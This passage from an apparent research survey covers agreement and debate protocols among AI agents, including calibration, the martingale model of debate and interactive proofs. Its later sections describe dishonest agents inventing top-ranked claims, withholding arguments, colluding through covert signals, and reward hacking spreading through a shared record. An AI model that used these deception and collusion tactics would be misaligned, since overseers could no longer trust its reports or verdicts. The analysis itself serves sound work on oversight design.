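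These are worst-case limits, and many conversations would be far shorter. A more serious problem is that approximate agreement makes the two-coin failure common. If the coins land heads 51% of the time, the agents' estimates are never more than two percentage points apart before they speak. They already agree by the standard of the example, so a protocol that stops at agreement ends before either has learned anything from the other.

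Aaronson notes that agents can also nearly agree for many steps and then disagree violently. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) shows that reaching lasting agreement can take far longer than sharing the evidence. In its example, each agent observes a number from 1 to *k*, and at the first step the agents in effect reveal only whether their numbers lie at either end of the range. If *k* is 1,024 and the numbers are 500 and 600, the exchange takes 425 steps, whereas an agent could state its number in 10 bits.

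Computation is another obstacle, since a perfect Bayesian has to keep track of every possible state of the world. Aaronson designed a sampling procedure that lets agents with limited computing power imitate perfect Bayesians, but its running time is exponential in 1/ε⁶, and 1/ε⁶ is a million when ε is 0.1.

### Calibration in place of perfect rationality

An overseer who reads a list of announced estimates can rarely tell whether the agents reasoned as Aumann's theorem requires. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023) prove in *Rational Dialogues* that any finite sequence of alternating estimates could be the start of a conversation between two perfect Bayesians, provided that when one claims certainty, the other agrees at once. In one of their examples, each agent announces 1/4 twice and then 3/4. Argument protocols are easier to check, because a program can test whether a claim follows from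 its stated premises.

In *Tractable Agreement Protocols*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2024) replace perfect rationality with a condition that can be tested against outcomes. In their example, a doctor and a predictive model discuss a new case every day, each with different information about the patient. The two take turns giving estimates until they agree within ε, and then learn the true outcome.

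The condition is *conversation calibration*. If the model is calibrated, the outcome occurred on 60% of the days on which the doctor said 30% in round 2 and the model replied 60% in round 3. More generally, let *p*ₜ be the model's estimate on day *t* and *y*ₜ the outcome, which is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if not. For every round in which the model speaks and every pair of figures, the sum of *p*ₜ − *y*ₜ over the matching days must be zero. The doctor has to meet the same condition in the other rounds. Perfect Bayesians with a correct prior meet it automatically, but agents can also meet it without a common prior or any prior at all.

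If both parties are calibrated and there are enough days, they agree within ε after at most 1/(ε²δ) rounds on all but a fraction δ of the days. This matches Aaronson's limit. Over those days, their final estimates also have a lower squared error than either party's initial estimates, and the improvement is larger after longer conversations. If the parties exchange recommended actions instead of probabilities, the limit falls to 1/(εδ), or 100 rounds when ε and δ are both 0.1.

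Collina and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that wraps around any predictive model and keeps it approximately calibrated, whoever the other party is. A designer could therefore use a language model's raw estimates without assuming they are calibrated. But the algorithm needs a long series of cases with known outcomes, which a hospital may have but a team deciding on a single evacuation does not.

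### When agreement matches the pooled information

Calibration does not solve the two-coin problem. Suppose two agents each toss a fair coin every day, see only their own coin, and always give a 50% probability that the coins match. The coins match on about half the days, so both agents are calibrated, and they agree immediately. Their average squared error is 0.25, while an agent that saw both coins would have an error of zero. Collina and colleagues guarantee accuracy relative to the parties' initial predictions, not relative to the pooled benchmark.

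*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives a condition under which agreement does bring accuracy. The agents' information must be *substitutes*, meaning roughly that what one agent knows is less useful to someone who already knows what the other knows. Readings from two thermometers in the same room are an example. Under a strong form of this condition, two agents using Aaronson's protocol come within a chosen error ε of the pooled estimate after exchanging a number of bits proportional to 1/ε³. Once they are close to agreement, they also stay close.

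The coins are the opposite case, because together they settle the question but neither is informative alone. Most of the evidence about the bridge is similar. A high river matters much more if the dam is about to release water, and vice versa. Inquiry is most useful when agents hold complementary facts like these, which is also when exchanging estimates is least reliable. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication* shows that agreement also becomes less reliable as the same information is split among more agents.

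### Agreement between people and AI systems

Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, asks how much communication *N* agents, some human and some artificial, need in order to agree approximately on *M* separate objectives. For some choices of objectives, any protocol needs a number of bits that grows at least in proportion to

*M N*² log(1/ε).

Neither unlimited computing power nor a common prior removes the need for this communication. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) gives a stronger lower bound for a class of protocols in which agents start with different priors and must first construct a common one. The communication required grows at least in proportion to *M N*²(*D*ν + log(1/ε)), where ν measures how far apart the priors are and *D* is the number of possible states of the world.

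Nayebi concludes that encoding all human values is intractable and that people should agree on a small set of objectives instead. The strength of this argument depends on which bound applies. With ten agents, 100 objectives and ε = 0.01, the first bound comes to about 66,000 bits, or 8 kilobytes, up to a constant factor. That is no obstacle, and the bound becomes prohibitive only with an enormous number of objectives or agents. The second bound grows much faster. Thirty yes-or-no facts give about a billion possible states, so even two agents with one objective and ν = 0.1 could need hundreds of millions of bits.

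Nayebi also calculates an upper limit on the number of steps two agents with limited computing power would need to agree under one protocol. The limit exceeds the number of atoms in the universe, even with a common prior and very loose standards of agreement, but it does not show that agreement must take that many steps. All these results assume that agents report their estimates honestly.

### Do language models meet the premises?

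Copies of one model come closer to a common prior than different models or people do. But in the experiments of Hao and colleagues, identical requests to one model often produced different answers, so even a single copy probably lacks a stable prior. The required updating is also very unlike ordinary conversation. In one of Aaronson's examples, Alice puts the chance of useful quantum computers by 2050 at 90% and Bob puts it at 5%. If both are ideal Bayesians with a common prior, Alice should expect Bob's next estimate, after he hears hers, to be 90% on average.

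*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) proposes a simpler model of *multi-agent debate*, in which several language models answer a question, read each other's answers, revise their own over a few rounds and then vote. Unlike in adversarial debate before a judge, no model has a side to defend.

In this model, an agent gives each possible answer a weight and chooses an answer with probability proportional to its weight. After reading *n* answers, including its own, it adds 1 to the weight of an answer each time it appears. Let *W* be the agent's total weight, *p* the share on the correct answer and *c* the number of correct answers it reads. Its new share is

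(*Wp* + *c*)/(*W* + *n*).

If the agents it reads have the same *p* on average, the expected value of *c* is *np*, and the expected new share is (*Wp* + *np*)/(*W* + *n*) = *p*. A quantity whose expected next value always equals its current value is called a *martingale*. For instance, an agent with 7 of its 10 units of weight on the correct answer moves to 80% if it reads five correct answers and to 47% if it reads five wrong ones, but its expected share stays at 70%.

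Discussion can make a group's majority vote less accurate even if its members remain as accurate on average. If five agents each have a 70% chance of being right on a yes-or-no question and err independently, a majority vote is right 84% of the time. If they talk until they all give the same answer, and each is still right 70% of the time, the vote is also right only 70% of the time.

Choi and colleagues tested groups of five agents on seven sets of questions. The table gives average accuracy when every agent could read all the others' answers:

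| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote without discussion | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Two rounds of discussion, then vote | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Three rounds, then vote | 71.1% | 67.9% |
| Five rounds, then vote | 70.5% | 67.6% |

The average accuracy of individual agents stayed roughly flat from round to round, as the model predicts. But the arithmetic questions account for much of Qwen's result. On those, a vote without discussion was right 99% of the time, and a vote after three rounds only 67%. Without arithmetic, Qwen's averages are 73.2% for a vote alone and 73.4% for two rounds of discussion followed by a vote. A larger Qwen model, with 32 billion parameters, did about equally well with or without discussion on the two sets of questions that Choi and colleagues tried. When they gave the smaller Qwen agents different personas, discussion did slightly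 better than a vote alone on medical questions, but worse on school mathematics.

Experiments by Hao and colleagues offer some independent support, since agents that switched to a peer's answer introduced about as many errors as they corrected.

The theorem assumes that agents count answers without weighing reasons, so a wrong answer influences them as much as a right one. It also assumes that they have no private evidence, only the same question. An agent that reports the dam release gives the others a premise they lacked, as well as adding a vote for North Hill. The theorem therefore does not show that inquiry is pointless. A martingale could not produce the large gains from forced disclosure on HiddenBench.

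Choi and colleagues looked for ways to break the martingale. When they prevented agents from abandoning a correct answer, Qwen's accuracy on formal logic after five rounds rose from 50% to 68%, but this requires knowing the correct answer in advance. Having agents lean towards the majority's previous answer instead raised Qwen's average after five rounds from 70.8% to as much as 75.8%, still below the 76.9% achieved by voting without discussion.

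Later work treats the martingale as a baseline that real discussions can beat. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts it with a theorem by Hu and colleagues, who model debate as inference about an underlying concept. In their model, the expected accuracy of the next round is higher if at least one current answer fits the true concept well, and under further conditions debate outperforms a majority vote. The two theorems are compatible because they make different assumptions about whether agents can recognise a good answer, an ability that probably varies between models. *When Debate Helps* (2026) found that debate improved little on a vote for Qwen2.5-3B but gave a persistent gain for Qwen3-4B, a newer model of similar size, under the same protocol.

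### Confidence as a signal

Agents that cannot judge each other's reasoning might still use each other's confidence. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) extends the model of Choi and colleagues by having agents weight answers by confidence. If confidence is positively correlated with correctness, the expected share on the correct answer rises from round to round. Suppose 70% of answers are right, and right answers carry an average weight of 1.2 and wrong ones 0.8. Each answer then adds an average weight of 0.84 to the correct option and 0.24 to the wrong ones, so the correct option receives 78% of the new weight. If the two weights were reversed, it would receive 61%, and discussion would pull the group away from the truth. The paper also proposes making the initial answers more diverse, which raises the group's chance of success at the start but leaves the martingale intact afterwards.

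The benefit in practice may be small. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) describes a comparison by Chen and colleagues in which weighting votes by calibrated confidence did only slightly better than weighting them by raw confidence or counting them equally.

Confidence is also most informative before agents have influenced each other. In Ni and Zou's experiments, some models adopted the majority's wrong answer while still representing the premise behind their original answer, so confidence stated after discussion may partly reflect the group's opinion. Designers who want to weight answers by confidence should therefore record it before the discussion starts and check it against known outcomes.

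## Dishonest and colluding participants

The theorems on exchanging probabilities assume that agents report their estimates honestly, and the theorems on inquiry dialogues assume that agents follow a prescribed strategy. An agent with its own aim may instead withhold what it knows, invent claims, flood the dialogue with moves, or coordinate with other agents. These departures do different kinds of damage because they affect different steps of Black and Hunter's proofs.

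### Which step fails

| Departure | Step that fails | What is lost | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding | An agent that closes has nothing left to add | Completeness of both kinds of inquiry; soundness of warrant inquiries | Termination; soundness of argument inquiries |
| Inventing | Everything in the commitment stores comes from Σ₁ ∪ Σ₂ | Soundness of both kinds of inquiry; completeness of warrant inquiries | Completeness of argument inquiries, if the agent also discloses everything relevant and the dialogue ends |
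| Flooding with invented claims | The agents can build only finitely many arguments | Termination | Nothing useful, because a dialogue that never ends has no outcome |
| Coordinating | None | Nothing, if every agent still follows the strategy | Everything, on the same condition |

If a participant invents a claim during a warrant inquiry, the proof that every branch of the agents' tree also appears in the pooled tree no longer works, so the agents' tree may have extra branches. An extra defeater can lead the agents to reject a conclusion that the pooled beliefs support, and an extra reply to a defeater can lead them to accept one that the pooled beliefs do not support.

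Only an agent that invents claims can flood a dialogue forever. But an agent that uses only its actual beliefs, like the one with 81 beliefs, can still prolong the dialogue for days without invalidating any step of the proof, and so push the overseer to end it early.

The proofs do not assume that the agents are independent, and each step concerns one agent's own conduct, so coordination does not invalidate any step. Two agents that plan every move together will still reach the right result if both follow the exhaustive strategy. Coordination is dangerous because it can remove the agent that would have objected. A dialogue ends only when both agents close, so an agent that wants to suppress an objection has to hope that the other cannot raise it, or get the other to keep quiet.

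### A lie at the top rank

In the mammogram dialogue, the argument from pregnancy defeats the argument for a mammogram, and the dialogue returns nothing. Suppose the first 16 moves stay the same, but the surgeon's agent aims to get the mammogram done. At move 17, it asserts without evidence that the patient is not pregnant (¬*preg*), at preference level 1.

The move is legal because nobody has made this assertion before and it changes the dialectical tree: ¬*preg* at level 1 is a proper defeater of an argument that relies on *preg* at level 2. The patient's agent can counter the lie only with its level 2 belief, which is too weak, so it closes. The surgeon's agent closes too, and the dialogue ends after 19 moves. Because the objection has been defeated, the dialogue returns the argument for a mammogram, even though the patient's agent was honest and exhaustive throughout.

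The surgeon's agent didn't need to lie in this case. If it had never opened an inquiry on its rule about pregnancy, the patient's agent would have had no reason to mention the pregnancy. But withholding works only when an agent has information the others lack. If the patient's agent also had the rule, it could raise the whole objection by itself, and the surgeon's agent could still defeat it by asserting ¬*preg*.

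The lie succeeds even if it only ties in rank with the truth. At level 2 it would be a blocking defeater of the argument from pregnancy, and only a proper defeater may answer a blocking one, so the honest agent would have no reply. Raising the true belief to level 1 wouldn't help, because a lie at level 1 would tie with it. The lie fails only if it has a worse rank than the belief it contradicts.

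A speaker must therefore not set the rank of its own claims. In Black and Hunter's system, though, agents state the rank as part of each assertion. Parsons, McBurney and Wooldridge, in *Some preliminary steps towards a meta-theory for formal inter-agent dialogues*, assume that both agents agree on the ranks, and they acknowledge this as a limitation. A designer could instead have a program rank each claim based on the document it cites. If claims that cite no document got level 3 or worse, the denial of the pregnancy would defeat nothing, and the protocol would reject it as irrelevant.

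Giving every belief the same rank is simpler, but it creates a different problem. Every successful attack is then a tie, and a tie cannot answer another tie, so a lie could no longer rescue an argument that an honest agent has attacked. However, any participant could veto any conclusion by denying one of the facts behind it, for example by asserting that the patient has no pain.

### What one honest participant secures

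The lie succeeded even though one agent did everything the theorems require of it. To see what that agent's conduct still guarantees, suppose agent 1 follows the exhaustive strategy, while agent 2 may make any legal move. Let *C* be the combined contents of the commitment stores when a warrant inquiry ends with a matched close.

1. The last two moves are closes, and one of them is agent 1's. A close adds nothing to the stores, so at the end agent 1 has no legal assertion that it can build from its own beliefs and agent 2's store.
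2. Suppose that adding all of agent 1's private beliefs Σ₁ to *C* would change the tree below the root argument. Some branch would then gain a new argument B. Agent 1 could build B, and asserting it would change the tree, so the assertion would be legal. This contradicts step 1.
3. The tree built from *C* ∪ Σ₁ is therefore the same as the tree built from *C*.

The verdict is therefore the one that the public record and all of agent 1's beliefs together support. The dialogue can't close without agent 1's consent, so no conclusion can stand while agent 1 can build an unstated objection from its beliefs and the record. Black and Hunter do not state this result, which is an inference from their 2009 definitions. It doesn't depend on what agent 2 believes or intends.

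The guarantee ensures that agent 1's objections are heard, but they can still fail. In the 19-move dialogue, the record includes the false claim that the patient is not pregnant, and the record together with the honest agent's beliefs does support a mammogram. The guarantee also doesn't cover objections that need a belief agent 2 is hiding, such as the belief that the patient is pregnant in the 15-move version.

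Agent 1 also cannot ensure that the dialogue returns a well-supported conclusion. Suppose it has *q* and *q* → *t* and opens a warrant inquiry on *t*. Agent 2 immediately asserts an invented argument for *t* from *p*. This argument becomes the root, and Agent 2 later defeats it by asserting ¬*p*. Agent 1's own argument would not change the tree below that root, so the protocol forbids Agent 1 from asserting it. The dialogue returns nothing, even though nobody has disputed *q* or *q* → *t*.

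The reasoning should extend to larger groups, but this is also an inference, since Black and Hunter prove their results only for two agents. Suppose the agents speak in a fixed order and a dialogue ends when all of them close in succession. Every honest agent then has to consent to ending it, and the three steps above apply to each one. Honest agents can also combine their beliefs through argument inquiries. The completeness proof requires only that whoever holds a relevant fact or rule will bring it up. Any relevant belief held by an honest agent therefore enters the record, although invented claims may still defeat the arguments built on it.

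There is an exception when rules form a circle, because the protocol allows only one inquiry on each rule. A dishonest agent can create such a circle. In the earlier example, two agents with seven beliefs failed to derive *f*. Without the rule *d* → *a*, which completes the circle, they succeed. But if a third agent opens an inquiry on *d* → *a* at the point where agent 2 did before, they fail in the same way. The protocol allows this because it doesn't require an agent to believe a rule before opening an inquiry on it. Letting agents reopen inquiries would remove this weakness too.

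In the evacuation case, only one agent holds each of the four decisive facts, so a single dishonest agent can withhold one of them from the dialogue. A designer could give each fact to two agents. Suppose each holder discloses a fact with 90% probability, independently of the others. The agents then disclose all four facts 66% of the time with one holder per fact and 96% of the time with two. If the two holders of each fact always act together, so that either both disclose it or both fail to, the probability with two holders drops back to 66%.

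### When hiding an argument pays

Researchers in argumentation have studied agents that choose their moves to get a particular result. In *On the Outcomes of Formal Inter-agent Dialogues*, Parsons, Wooldridge and Amgoud (2003) asked how far such tactics can change a dialogue's outcome when the agents' beliefs stay the same. Their agents are all thoughtful and skeptical, which means they assert or accept a claim only if their argument for it survives every attack they know of.

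This is not enough to prevent mistakes. In one example, agent F believes *a*, *a* → *b* and ¬*c*, and agent G believes ¬*c* → ¬*b*. Because ¬*c* and ¬*c* → ¬*b* outrank the other beliefs, pooling all four would lead the agents to reject *b*. But when F asserts *b*, G accepts it, because G has never heard that *c* is false. F has no argument against *b* either, so neither agent is deceiving the other.

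The order of assertions matters too. In a second example, F can argue for *c* through either *b* or *f*. G believes *b*, and also that *b* and *f* exclude each other. If F argues through *b*, G accepts *c*. If F starts with *f*, it gives G the means to attack both arguments, and G will not accept *c* even if F then argues through *b*.

This is a defect from the point of view of *mechanism design*, the branch of economics that designs rules to produce good outcomes among self-interested participants, though Parsons and colleagues point out that one could welcome it as room for rhetorical skill. They show that the order of assertions stops mattering exactly when the claims that agents accept are the ones their pooled beliefs support. The only way they see to ensure this is the exhaustive strategy, in which agents assert everything that might be relevant, but an agent that benefits from tactics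 has no reason to adopt it.

Rahwan, Larson and Tohmé's *A Characterisation of Strategy-Proofness for Grounded Argumentation Semantics* examines whether honesty is the best strategy when all agents reveal their arguments at once and a judge applies the cautious "grounded" standard. Each agent has one *focal argument* that it wants the judge to accept. The procedure is *strategy-proof* if no agent can do better than by revealing exactly the arguments it has, whatever the others reveal.

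In general it is not strategy-proof. Their example is abstract, but it could describe four arguments about the bridge, each of which defeats the next:

1. The operator confirmed the dam report this morning.
2. The dam report is out of date.
3. The dam is about to release water, according to the report.
4. The bridge will stay open.

One agent has arguments 1 and 4 and wants the judge to accept argument 4, the bridge argument. Two other agents have arguments 2 and 3. If everyone reveals everything, argument 1 (the operator's confirmation) defeats argument 2, so argument 3 (the dam report) stands and argument 4 fails. If the first agent hides argument 1, argument 2 defeats argument 3 and the judge accepts argument 4, even though the agent has not lied.

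Rahwan and colleagues prove that agents never gain by hiding arguments if no agent has an argument that attacks that agent's own focal argument, either directly or through a chain like this one. If agents can also make up arguments, the proof of strategy-proofness further requires that no argument an agent lacks would defend that agent's focal argument, directly or through a chain.

That second condition is very demanding. If anyone can attack the focal argument, the agent only needs to contradict the attack, which a language model can nearly always do. Denying the pregnancy is such a defence. The first condition is more plausible, but agents may not know whether it holds, since other agents' arguments can link two arguments that seemed unrelated. These results also assume that arguments are indivisible, so they do not cover agents that each hold part of an argument, as in the mammogram dialogue.

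### What "resistant to corruption" means

Another approach is to assume that agents may cheat and study how hard it is for them to profit. Maher (2016), in *Resistance to Corruption of Strategic Argumentation*, studies a game between two players with private arguments. One wants a certain argument accepted and the other wants to prevent this. They take turns adding arguments to a common pool, and a player loses if it cannot leave the pool in a state that favors its side.

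Maher considers two forms of corruption. In *espionage*, one player secretly learns the other's arguments. In *collusion*, the players agree in advance who will win and then act out a game that looks normal. A game is *resistant* to collusion if finding a sequence of legal moves that gives the agreed result belongs to a higher complexity class than finding one legal move in honest play. It is resistant to espionage if finding a strategy that wins against every possible reply belongs to a higher complexity class than finding one such move. Both definitions rely on the standard but unproved assumption that these complexity classes differ.

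Under the grounded standard, finding a legal move is NP-complete, finding a collusive sequence is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, and exploiting espionage is PSPACE-complete. Each problem is thought to be harder than the one before, so the game resists both collusion and espionage. Under the "stable" standard, the judge must accept or reject every argument, but there may be several consistent ways to do so. The game then resists espionage, but it does not resist collusion if a player aims to have its argument accepted in at least one of these ways, or in all of them. Maher extends the resistance results to many rule-based languages. These do not include Defeasible Logic Programming, which Black and Hunter adapted, although Maher shows that finding a move in it is NP-hard.

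Under the 2016 rules, a colluding player can lose on purpose in a fairly obvious way, by adding an unnecessary argument that later defeats the player's own best reply. *Corruption and Audit in Strategic Argumentation* (Maher, 2020) therefore requires each move to be *minimal*, meaning that no smaller part of it would have achieved the player's aim. This doesn't disadvantage honest players, because Maher proves that for every non-minimal move there is a minimal one that is at least as good. With this rule, the game resists collusion for every aim in the 2016 paper, under both standards. Resistance is now measured against the computation needed to play a whole game honestly.

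Players can still collude under a "resistant" protocol, possibly without anyone noticing. Maher gives a tiny game in which a player has two possible replies, one winning and one losing. Since the player doesn't know the opponent's arguments, both replies are reasonable. A colluding player can pick the losing one, and no rule could forbid that without also restricting honest players.

There are other reasons not to rely on computational hardness to prevent collusion. Complexity classes describe how the computation needed for the hardest cases grows with size, and actual disputes may be small or easy. If two players have ten arguments each, the common pool can have only about a million different contents. Counting whose turn it is, that makes about two million positions, which a computer could search completely. Honest play is also hard in the worst case, so agents that can manage it are probably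 dealing with cases where they could manage collusion too.

Two colluding agents in an inquiry don't have to solve Maher's problem, which is hard because both players must keep making effective moves until one of them has none left. They can put the argument they want on the record and close the dialogue. They might also coordinate through covert signals in messages that look ordinary, which a check on the legality of moves would not detect.

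### Cheating that spreads through a shared record

Agents can collude without a plan. When they can see one another's work, one agent breaking a rule may lead others to break it too. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

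In many of the experiments, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' submissions, each with a label showing whether the system had accepted it. The figures below come from several experiments, mostly with the model gpt-5.6-luna:

| What the agents had seen | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because they worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, labelled as accepted | 94% |
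| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had checked, and nearly always rejected | 34% |

The reviewer in the last row approved only 1 of 172 cheats. But the rejected cheats stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw them went on to cheat. Vaid suggests two explanations. The "accepted" label may act as permission, which would explain why the label matters so much. The record also shows agents a method that works, which would explain why many agents copied cheats that the system had rejected.

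In teams whose record was still empty, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, even without a bad example to follow. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the instructions saying that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests. When single agents got the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. When Vaid removed it from the team instructions, only 4 of 68 did.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the unlabelled work of six neighbors. Every network had one planted cheater and 64 planted honest agents. The share of other agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. When the honest agents warned that the test was faulty, the share reached only 12%. In small teams, one warning reduced the number of cheaters from 61 of 80 to 12, and a second reduced it to 2. But once the record had labelled the cheat as accepted,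 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

These results weaken the case for relying on one honest participant, since an agent that is honest when tested alone may not stay honest in a group. They also suggest a risk in any system that keeps a public record and announces which moves it accepts. If a gate accepts an invented premise because its form is correct, other agents may conclude that invented premises are allowed. The experiments do not show that this happens in inquiry dialogues. All the tasks were programming problems with a test that honest work could not pass, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them.

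Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid cautions that the ranking may depend on the setting, because another study found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats much more often than GPT-5.5 did. Cheating did not always carry over to a new problem. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those whose first problem had an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. In the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

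### Errors that models share

Agents can make the same mistakes without influencing one another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared many models on multiple-choice questions and found that when two models were both wrong, they often gave the same wrong answer. Two related Llama models agreed on 97% of the questions they both got wrong, which is unsurprising, but two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, agreed on 99.87%. More accurate models also tended to share more of their errors, so replacing weak models with strong ones may make a group less diverse.

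*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that on questions some of its models got wrong, those models chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. With errors this similar, a majority vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, which the paper takes to mean that the group collectively knew the answer. That figure is weaker evidence of this than it seems, because if the questions had four options each, 15 models guessing independently at random would include a right answer 98.7% of the time.

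Shared errors do not violate any premise of the dialogue theorems, but they matter when an overseer treats the agents as independent sources. Giving each fact to two agents may help much less if both are copies of one model, because they may well overlook the same line in a document. Using different models helps only if their mistakes differ. A designer has to measure whether they do, because knowing that the models come from different companies is a poor guide.

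## Guarantees that do not assume honest participants

An agent that follows the exhaustive strategy can get its objections heard in an inquiry, but another agent can still defeat them with an invented claim. Since 1985, computer scientists have studied interactive proofs, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover that may lie. These proofs protect better against lies, but they require conditions that inquiry dialogues rarely meet.

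### Questioning a single prover

Suppose a color-blind technician has two cables that look identical to her, and a prover claims that one is red and the other green. She can test the claim as follows:

1. She shows the prover both cables, one in each hand.
2. She puts them behind her back and secretly tosses a coin. If it lands heads, she swaps them.
3. She shows them again and asks whether she swapped them.

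If the colors differ, the prover can always answer correctly. If they are the same, the prover cannot tell from the cables how the coin landed, so a dishonest prover, however capable, has only a 1/2 chance of being right. The chance of being right in all *k* rounds is then (1/2)ᵏ, which is 1 in 1,024 for ten rounds and less than one in a million for 20.

Repetition also helps with a prover that is honest but fallible. If it makes a mistake in 5% of rounds, it will get all 20 right only 36% of the time. Instead of requiring all 20, the technician could accept the claim if at least 16 answers are right. The honest prover would then convince her 99.7% of the time, and a liar 0.6% of the time.

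Interactive proofs can check far harder claims. In 1992, Adi Shamir proved that they cover every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. But the problem must have a precise mathematical definition. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that the theorem fails when a computation consults a "black box" such as human judgment. A verifier also can't use an interactive proof to check a dam report that only the prover has seen.

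*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) partly overcomes the black-box problem for *robust* computations, whose result stays the same if a small share of the black box's answers change. Suppose the verdict on a contract depends on 1,000 human judgments and can change only if more than 10% of them do. To reverse the verdict, a prover must falsify more than 100 judgments, and 44 random checks have a more than 99% chance of catching at least one. The full protocol also verifies that the prover asked the right questions and combined the answers correctly. The method doesn't work for a contract that a single bad clause can ruin.

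### Separating two provers

A verifier can also question two provers separately. They may agree on a plan beforehand, but they may not communicate during the questioning.

Suppose three feuding families must stay in different shelters, but there are only two shelters. Two provers falsely claim to have a suitable arrangement. In each round, the verifier picks a family at random for each prover and asks where that family will stay. The answers must match if both questions are about the same family and differ otherwise.

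The provers' best plan is to memorize one arrangement in which two families share a shelter. They fail only when the verifier asks one prover about one of those families and the other prover about the other, which happens in two of the nine equally likely cases. Each prover has eight possible lists of answers, and none of the 64 combinations passes more often. The provers therefore pass a round with probability at most 7/9, and pass 20 rounds with probability at most 0.7%. If there were three shelters, honest provers could always pass.

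The guarantee fails if the provers can communicate. The first can always name shelter A, while the second names A if both questions are about the same family and B if they are not. They then pass every round even though no arrangement exists. The second prover needs only one bit of information per round to do this.

This kind of proof works even if the provers want to collude, as long as they cannot communicate during the proof. That makes it attractive for copies of one language model, which in effect start with a shared plan. An inquiry dialogue cannot offer the same protection, because its agents all read the same public record. A designer could question copies separately, with earlier messages removed from their context, but this would expose only lies that the copies cannot tell consistently. For example, two agents that have agreed to say that the operator cancelled the dam release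 will give matching answers.

### Setting two debaters against each other

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), then at OpenAI, proposed a different safeguard in *AI safety via debate*. They wanted to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly:

1. Two agents receive a question, and each states an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
3. A human judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information.
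4. One agent's gain is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors.

Their example of counting prime numbers shows how this could help a weak judge. There are six primes from 1 to 16, but suppose Alice claims there are seven. Bob can pin down the lie by making her divide her count:

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | How she divides it | Half that Bob challenges |
|---|---|---|---|
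| 1–16 | 7 | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 1 in 9–12, 2 in 13–16 | 13–16 |
| 13–16 | 2 | 1 in 13–14, 1 in 15–16 | 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 1 | 15 is prime, 16 is not | 15 |

The judge only has to check that Alice's figures add up and that 15 is not prime. Doubling the range adds one challenge, so about 30 challenges are enough for numbers up to a billion.

Irving and colleagues prove that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a judge with modest computing power for which optimal play in a debate gives the right answer. Unlike Shamir's theorem, their result also holds when the computation consults a black box. It assumes that the debaters play optimally, however hard that is to compute, and that the judge applies the rules without error. For actual AI systems, debate requires that the debaters be roughly equal in strength and that lying be harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues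 treat as an empirical question.

### Debaters with limited computing power

Optimal play may require far more computation than any AI system can perform. In *doubly-efficient debate*, a 2023 protocol by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the honest debater needs only slightly more computation than it takes to solve the problem, and it wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

In the simplest version, Alice writes out every step of her computation, Bob points to one step he says is wrong, and the judge checks that step. The number of human judgments needed does not grow with the length of the computation. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculate that for a computation with about a million logic gates, it is enough for the judge to read 23 bits: 20 to identify the gate Bob disputes, and three for its output and two inputs.

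Human judgment is less predictable than a logic gate, so a second version works with probabilities. Suppose Alice is reviewing research on caffeine and excludes a study as flawed. She has to estimate what share of people would agree, say 75%. If Bob disputes her estimate, the judge asks a sample of people and rules against Alice if she is too far off. The honest side provably wins with probability at least 3/5. A majority over 101 independent debates would then be right about 98% of the time.

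This result depends on a constant *K*, which limits how sensitive the final answer is to human judgment. If the probability of each judgment shifts by at most *x*, the probability of the final answer must shift by less than *Kx*. The number of judgments needed is proportional to *K*² and does not depend on the length of the computation. But with the constants in the published protocol, a single dispute takes about 20 million judgments when *K* is 1, although a tighter proof might reduce this.

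Alice must also be able to write out an argument that people could check in full. For a large piece of software, that could mean justifying every line.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Alice could save this effort by dividing her claim into subclaims and defending only the one that Bob challenges, as in the prime-counting example. In the *obfuscated arguments problem*, however, a dishonest Alice exploits this method when both debaters have limited computing power. Suppose she claims that a huge number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. She divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. Bob can quickly test whether the number is prime and learn that it is not, so he knows one of her claims must be false, but he would have to factor the number to find out which.

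Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) address it in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. Alice is the prover, and Bob, the estimator, no longer has to find the flaw:

1. Alice says whether the main claim is true, and Bob estimates the probability that it is. Alice earns more the closer his estimate is to her answer.
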